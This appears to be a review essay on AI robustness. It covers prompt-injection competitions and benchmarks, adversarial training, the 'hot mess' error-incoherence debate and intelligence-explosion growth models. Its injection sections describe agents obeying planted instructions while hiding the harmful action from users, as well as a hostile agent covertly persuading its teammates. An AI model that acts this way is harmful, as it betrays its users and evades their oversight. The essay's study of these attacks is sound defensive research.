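Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually helps on hard problems. Similarly, more computation per move made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit. But longer reasoning can make a language model perform worse when the input is distracting.

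Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested models on trivially easy questions padded with irrelevant details. A typical question begins with an apple and an orange, adds up to five statements about probabilities, and then asks for the number of fruits, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned briefly or not at all, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length.

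The reasoning transcripts suggest that this happened because the models tried to use every piece of information in the question. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and built a calculation around them. More reasoning gives a model more opportunities to do this. The habit is presumably useful in ordinary exam questions, where most of the details matter. On standard arithmetic tests, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

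Long reasoning may cause the errors, or confusion may cause the long reasoning. Gema and colleagues used two methods that help to separate these possibilities. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also had each model answer every question five times with no set length, then compared its short answers with its long ones. Claude Opus 4 was less accurate with longer reasoning under both methods, so length itself probably caused some of the errors. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest, but it did not fall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. R1's long answers may therefore have been mostly a symptom of confusion.

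Lee and colleagues' results can be read in the same two ways. As the added text came to resemble the question more closely, their models reasoned for longer and gave fewer correct answers. Longer passages did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were responding to the text's content, not just its length.

The effect also varies between models. OpenAI's o3 was fairly steady on the questions about fruit. When the distractions were snippets of computer code, o3 became more accurate as Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. So longer reasoning can make a particular model more fragile on a particular kind of input, but not every capable model is affected.

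### Hostile instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, email or web page that an agent will read. The agent should treat this text as information, but may obey it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to show no sign of that action. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

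These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the chances depended on the task. Participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The competition also made attacks easier than they would normally be, because participants could see the conversation they were inserting text into.

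Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be fooled less often. But the p-value was 0.3, meaning a correlation at least this strong would arise about 30 per cent of the time even if capability and robustness were unrelated.

The trend is clearer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model of its generation, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 per cent. The more capable of two Amazon models was also more robust. Between companies, capability predicts robustness poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues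 conclude that a model's training affects its robustness more than its capability does.

More capable models could still be fragile in their own way if they had weaknesses that simpler models lack, such as being swayed by sophisticated arguments that a simpler model would not follow. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks and tried each one on all the other models, which allows a rough test of this idea. The attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to fool, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This is roughly what one would expect if Claude Opus 4.5 had only some of the weaknesses that the other models share. However, the collection included only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and many of them failed on some other models.

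In the same collection, the attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arises because the researchers included some attacks written to beat the older model but none written to beat the newer one.

### Whether abler models carry out harmful requests more fully

Other studies have found the opposite trend within some model families. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agents had to read. Attacks succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, but 8.4 per cent against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The rate for the newer GPT-5.4 was 12.6 per cent.

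| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano: 8.4% | Full size: 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion parameters: 20.9% | 32 billion: 25.7% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion: 29.9% | 8 billion: 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion: 18.7% | 27 billion: 13.8% |

The larger model was easier to attack in two of these families and harder in the other two. Across 16 of the models, the correlation between attack success and a test of general knowledge was −0.28, close to the figure from the competition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so the result is not good evidence of robustness.

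Competence may explain part of GPT-5's result, as with the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained, because a weak model can follow an attacker's instructions but make a mistake before it does any harm. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. GPT-5 completed the user's request in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs, compared with 63.3 per cent for GPT-5-Nano.

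A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5-Nano's lower competence does not fully explain why attacks on it succeed less often. Suppose each model is as good at carrying out the attacker's task as the user's. Dividing its attack success rate by its completion rate then estimates how often it obeys the attacker. The result is 28 per cent for GPT-5 and 13 per cent for GPT-5-Nano, so GPT-5 would still obey about twice as often. The gap would be narrower if the attacker's task were harder than the user's, which is possible. But the language model that judged the runs counted an attack as successful if the planted text influenced the agent's actions, even if the agent did not finish the attacker's task. Incompetence should therefore have hidden fewer cases than this calculation assumes.

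A model may also escape an attack because it gives up early, reads fewer files and so has fewer chances to find the hostile instruction. Attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps on the same tasks under normal conditions, with a correlation of about 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this correlation does not establish a cause, and they found no such relationship when they compared longer and shorter runs of the same model.

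A more capable model can also be a better attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tested teams of agents in which one member secretly tried to persuade the others to do something harmful. It succeeded in 67.6 per cent of cases with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and 81.7 per cent with one of 70 billion. The figures were 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 75.5 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1. But the hostile agent used the same model as its victims, so a stronger team also faced a more persuasive opponent.

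Two further tests avoided this problem by using fixed messages. When Nöther and colleagues placed a hostile instruction in a tool's output, the two Llama models were almost equally vulnerable, at 27.5 per cent for the smaller and 30.9 per cent for the larger. When they added one to the user's own request, a clear gap remained, at 52.0 and 64.1 per cent. The larger model may have followed its user's instructions more readily, or it may have been better at doing what the message required. Researchers could test these explanations by first having an ordinary user openly ask for the same action, then counting only the cases in which the model can do it.

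Even if competence explained the whole difference, the difference would still matter to the agent's owner, who suffers the same damage either way. But it would mean that more capable models are no easier to mislead, and that the harm comes from their being better at acting on what they have been told.

### What training for robustness achieves

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models only on questions they had already answered correctly, so that a model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks. They added a short string of text to each question and searched for a version of the string that changed the answer. Most of their tests involved simple decisions, such as whether an email was spam, and most of the models were small by current standards, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

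Without special training, larger models were often, but not consistently, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped much more than size. In each round, Howe and colleagues altered 200 examples to attack the current version of a model, added them to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mix of altered and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent after five rounds, and to below 5 per cent after more rounds. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues trained.

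Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total because each round used more. They also resisted a slightly different attack better, in which the hostile text appeared near the end of the question instead of at the very end. No model resisted the attack well when the text was at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model size they tested, doubling the computing power used for adversarial training forced the attacker to use more computing power to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. This advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they studied.

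By 2026, OpenAI was using the same basic method on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack a varied group of defenders, which learned to resist it. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and for completing the user's task, so the defenders could not succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

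Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on scenarios from the public competition that were held out of its training. GPT-Red, the trained attacker, succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, and success rates had fallen steadily with each successive OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition; one was initially marked as a success by mistake. On one especially difficult class of attack, the share resisted rose from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

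Capability and robustness therefore rose together over these generations, mainly because OpenAI worked on both. Capability did contribute to robustness, since GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and a stronger model makes a stronger opponent to train against. Greater capability also helps real attackers. With only one attempt and no chance to test it first, GPT-5.5 was already about as good at these attacks as the human participants, and GPT-Red was much better.

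The results for GPT-5.6 should be treated with caution, because the human attacks date from 2025 and were not designed to beat it, and the automated attacks came from GPT-Red, which had supplied its training examples. KataGo also resisted familiar attacks after similar training, until researchers trained a new attacker against the improved version. GPT-5.6 faced a somewhat harder test than familiar attacks alone, because GPT-Red could adapt during the exercise and the scenarios were new.

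Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on the strongest attacks and the kinds of task that they had held back from training. It resisted from just over 50 to 89 per cent of the attacks. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

Developers can also protect a finished model without retraining it. Nguyen and colleagues added warnings about planted instructions to the prompts of five models and tested them on attacks chosen because they usually worked. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. With the warnings, one Gemini model also completed far more of its users' tasks, but a Gemma model's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points. A few sentences in its instructions can thus make the same model easy or hard to disrupt, but they affect its capability much less predictably.

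## Whether more capable models make more erratic errors

A language model's answers vary even without faulty data or planted instructions, because it usually picks each word partly at random. It can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If this variation grew with capability, a very capable mind could go wrong without any bad input. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein proposed a similar idea, the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that behaviour tends to become less coherent as intelligence rises.

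### The survey behind the theory

Fourteen people took part in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked every entry by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in terms of how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

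In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which he called a pilot, one group judged intelligence and another judged coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entries that the first group considered more intelligent were the ones the second considered less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They all knew Sohl-Dickstein personally and had or were studying for a doctorate, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning.

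A larger sample would still leave two possible problems. The raters may have been judging how simple or predictable each entity was, since a thermostat seems perfectly coherent because one rule describes everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that a clever creature can look incoherent to people who don't understand what it is trying to do. The choice of institutions could also have produced a false pattern. An institution that is neither intelligent nor coherent is unlikely to become well known, so the two qualities could be negatively related among famous institutions even if unrelated among institutions in general.

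An entity can also become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80 to 40 per cent, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum post, points out that the US Congress ranked among the least coherent institutions, but would still pursue its aims effectively if it had the power to achieve almost anything.

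### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and most of the work took place in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and that average. A model that always makes the same mistake has only bias, and one whose mistakes scatter evenly around the right answer has only variance. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, or the share of the error that is erratic.

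This share can rise while a model becomes more reliable, as in this made-up example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 60% |

The newer model has less of both kinds of error. Its error incoherence is higher only because bias fell faster than variance.

Erratic errors are also easier to correct. Averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example, this would cut the newer model's error from 0.05 to 0.023, or 54 per cent, but the older model's only from 0.20 to 0.155, or about 23 per cent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. They warn that averaging is often impractical for an agent,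 which can't take back an email it has sent or restore a file it has destroyed.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest pattern was that a larger share of the models' error was erratic on the questions and repairs where they reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

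Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They divided each model's attempts into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more erratic. The same was true of software repairs when they divided the attempts by number of actions.

A critic of the study suggested another explanation, that long reasoning may simply make more answers look plausible. Suppose a two-line argument supports answer B, while answers C and D each need a page. Short attempts will mostly end at B and long ones will spread across all three because of how the question is built. The difference in spread would then be weak evidence about whether long reasoning disrupts a model.

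When Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that length itself is not the main cause of incoherence. A model that is unsure may both reason for longer and give different answers on different attempts. However, longer reasoning did seem to cause some of Claude Opus 4's errors on the fruit-counting questions that Gema and colleagues padded with distractions.

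### Model size

The effect of size depended on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also less erratic. On the hardest ones, error incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. Error incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions among Google's Gemma 3 models, but not among Meta's Llama 3 models.

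In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A is a matrix that sets the steepness in each direction. The surface is like a bowl, but curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so a route to the bottom is easy to miss. The researchers recorded 20,000 paths on which a conventional optimizer moved downhill in steps of fixed length. They turned each position and step into digits, and trained the networks to predict the next step as a language model predicts the next word.

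Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Since each network always chose its most probable next digit, the variance came from the different starting points, not from chance. It therefore differs from the variance in the language-model tests, where the question stayed the same. The smallest networks had low variance partly because after a while they could no longer follow the path and got stuck.

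### Objections to the measure

The web essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 100 per cent for incoherence although it is rarely wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would score zero. The essay also argues that a small network's bias in the optimizer test reflects lack of skill, so it cannot represent deliberate pursuit of a wrong goal. A forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

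Under Hägele and colleagues' formula for software repairs, error incoherence can closely follow the success rate. If a model's code passes a particular check in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single check it equals p, the pass rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time therefore has an error incoherence of 90 per cent.

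Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with the multiple-choice tests behind the main results about size. On these tests, error incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts. Graham and colleagues used the original study's code to score invented answers to a three-option question. Eight right answers out of nine gave an error incoherence of 1, the highest possible value, while the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gave 0.125.

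Suppose a weak and a strong model each answer 100 questions ten times. The weak model gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 questions and is right seven times in ten on the others. It departs from its usual answer 150 times and is wrong 650 times, so its error incoherence is 150/650, or 23 per cent. The strong model gives the same wrong answer every time on 10 questions and is right nine times in ten on the others. It departs from its usual answer 90 times and is wrong 190 times, so its error incoherence is 90/190, or 47 per cent. The strong model departs from its usual answer less often, but its error incoherence is about twice as high because it makes far fewer errors overall.

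Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four simpler measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same happened on GPQA. This removes most of the support that the tests of language models seemed to give the hot mess theory. The finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss this way, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, and lower accuracy would usually reduce error incoherence.

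### The researchers' reply and revisions

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also criticises how the researchers presented their results. In the abstract, they emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", although the results were mixed at best. In four of the five groups of MMLU questions, for instance, error incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models grew. The essay most harshly criticises the accompanying blog post, whose conclusions about superintelligence were based on experiments on much weaker systems.

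A member of the team accepted in a comment that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, overstated the implications. In another reply, the team apologised for the post, which was written more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper, arguing that more intelligent systems had more erratic errors in two of three settings, with mixed results in the third. The two were the survey and the optimizer test, so this defence relies on people's opinions and very small networks. Only the third setting compared language models of different sizes.

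The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses the original term, "incoherence", which the revised paper changes to "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent", and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They also clarify that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not how often they occur.

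The revised paper still predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Tech Policy Press' *The blind spot in AI safety* accepts the observations but argues that the conclusion for AI governance does not follow from them. A model with a high share of erratic errors can still make a dangerous amount of consistent error, because the share does not measure the amount of either kind.

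### Direct measures of consistency

Graham and colleagues measured how often models contradict themselves. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 they fine-tuned on insecure code held about 2.4, so narrow training on bad examples can make a capable model much more erratic. They chose questions on which a sensible model should not waver, and they do not claim to have proved that the leading models are coherent.

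The strongest models are also fairly consistent on some harder work. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each sample of simulated financial data three times. Three frontier models reached the same conclusion every time for 70 to 85 per cent of the samples. The smaller Qwen3-32B did so for 45 per cent of the samples with no real pattern and 15 per cent of those with a weak one. *CausalDS* (2026) found a similar contrast when models attempted each of 45 data-science tasks ten times. GPT-6 Astra's success on a task varied little between attempts, while GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

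*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) better supports the idea that capable models are more erratic. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 191 web research and customer-service tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although robustness and the accuracy of stated confidence generally improved with size. But only a third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent gets the same result, and the rest on whether it takes the same actions and uses similar amounts of computing power. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which would lower their consistency score even if every way worked.

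Errors can also build on one another within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported claims was 63 per cent at the start of an answer and rose by 14 per cent of that figure by the end. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it started at 11 per cent and rose by 153 per cent of that figure. These rises imply that about 28 per cent of the larger model's claims were unsupported by the end, compared with 72 per cent of the smaller one's, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

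A false claim also made the next claim more likely to be false, and this effect grew with model size. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest model's next claim was false 74 per cent of the time after a true claim and about 80 per cent after a false one, an increase by a factor of 1.08. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 29 per cent to about 50 per cent, a factor of 1.71. Even after a false claim, the larger model was still less likely than the smallest to make another.

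## When one improvement pays for the next

The dispute over Good's intelligence explosion is about whether gains in capability can compound, as errors can in a long answer. Few people deny that AI can help improve AI. The disagreement is over how much one improvement contributes to the next, and whether that contribution can keep up as the easy improvements run out.

### The proportionality thesis and its critics

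Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor does the same, and so on. After 50 generations, the latest machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), no machine in the series reaches 2.7 times the first one's intelligence.

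Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers offers too little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers's example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design skill are different things. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design skill alone, but the example would give it little support, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

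Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return a machine gets when it invests its thinking in improving that thinking. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if some of the neutrons had not appeared after a delay. The speed of a feedback process therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns.

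Yudkowsky expects high returns for AI, partly because human evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each large gain in mental ability. He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. The evolutionary evidence suggests that improvements did not become much harder on the way to human intelligence, but it cannot show what happens above that level.

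The AI researcher François Chollet took the opposite view in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving but has made only steady progress, because whenever one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially and that people find ways around shortages. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, even though their experiments would still take time.

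The world economy refutes Chollet's general statement that no complex real system grows exponentially. But it is weaker evidence for an explosion, because exponential growth means a constant percentage each year, and the numbers of workers and machines were also rising. Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can test millions of moves quickly and cheaply. Many experiments in AI research take much longer and cost far more.

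Chollet also connected the two claims against runaway intelligence. He suggested that mental illness among people with very high IQs may arise because a brain with smarter parts has trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky replied that exceptionally clever chimpanzees would probably have more neurological disorders too, and that this did not stop humans from becoming much cleverer than chimpanzees. The large population studies of mental disorders give Chollet's suggestion little support.

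### Why later improvements may cost more

Thorstad's strongest reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

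However, gains can still compound if the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The chip industry managed this for four decades by adding researchers, and making an AI cheaper to run in effect adds researchers too.

A second obstacle is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. Even if the steps that take up nine-tenths of a job became instantaneous, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Thorstad expects physical limits to cause some of these bottlenecks. The best chips already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build.

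Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary forecast needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its original level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Similarly, a famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the total to level off at about 11 billion. These arguments are good reasons to doubt that rapid growth can continue for very long, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a hundredfold gain could happen before it slows.

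*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) shows how growing difficulty could prevent an intelligence explosion even if a machine puts ever more effort into improving itself. Following Bostrom, Benthall sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

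Benthall then considers how a machine could become better at prediction. Its calculations can become more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. It can improve its starting assumptions only with evidence from the world. Benthall concludes that self-improvement by rewriting software is too limited to cause an explosion. This does not follow, because the limits may be far above the machine's starting ability. The argument also does not rule out an explosion in which machines buy hardware and run experiments as well as rewrite their software.

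### Chess ratings

Chess seems to offer a way to measure how quickly returns diminish. In a 2018 blog post for Princeton's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen along a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like this, Felten argued, there will be no intelligence explosion. In his version of the equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so when intelligence rises from 100 to 10,000, the rate only doubles.

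Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance.

The chess example is hard to interpret because the pattern of improvement depends on the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess skill, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 200 points raises the odds to about 3.2 to 1, because each further 100 points multiplies them by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously right. This problem clearly applies to the two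 games, but less clearly to the other tasks.

Chess programs also do not design their successors, so their ratings can show how much computing power it takes to gain another 100 points, but not whether those points would help anyone gain the next 100.

### The growth equation

Economists often represent feedback of this kind with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly current capability affects that rate. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 1, the rate also doubles, so A grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, which is exponential growth. As A rises, that percentage shrinks if r is less than 1 and grows if r is more than 1.

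When A starts at 1 and r is not 1, the solution after t periods is

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)).

Suppose k is 0.1, so A initially grows by 10 per cent per period. After 50 periods, kt is 5. With r = 0.7, the expression in square brackets is 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.5, and A is 2.5 to the power 3.33, or about 21. With r = 1, the solution is e^(kt), so A is e^5, or about 148. With r = 1.2, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.2 × 5, or zero, and the power is −5, so A grows without limit as period 50 approaches.

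| Period | A if r = 0.7 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 14 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 20 | 134 | 312.5 million |
| 50 | 21 | 148 | No finite value |

The last column is easier to understand as a series of doublings. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 6.5 periods and each later one takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 periods. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last.

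Critics who say that returns diminish are claiming that r is below 1. If they are right, improvement continues without an explosion. With r = 0.7, A is 21 times its original level after 50 periods and still rising. Progress stops only under a different equation that includes a ceiling.

The table also shows why the early part of the curve is a poor guide to long-term growth. At period 10, the three values are 2.4, 2.7 and 3.1, and measurements of AI capability are usually too rough to tell them apart. Ord warns that the long-term result is extremely sensitive to small differences near the border between two kinds of growth.

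### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that gives r a more concrete meaning. In Ord's notation, its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β).

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.
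- β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so percentage growth slows. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

AI could change this by turning better technology into more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for its efficiency, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the amount of research labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

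dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1 − β) = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β).

With C held constant, this is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning that the additional research labour more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas. The same field can therefore have an exponent below or above 1, depending on who does the research. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 0.7 with a fixed number of human researchers and 1.2 with AI researchers.

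*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates of what is essentially the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The plausible ranges for chess and vision extend from below 1 to above it, while the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above 1.

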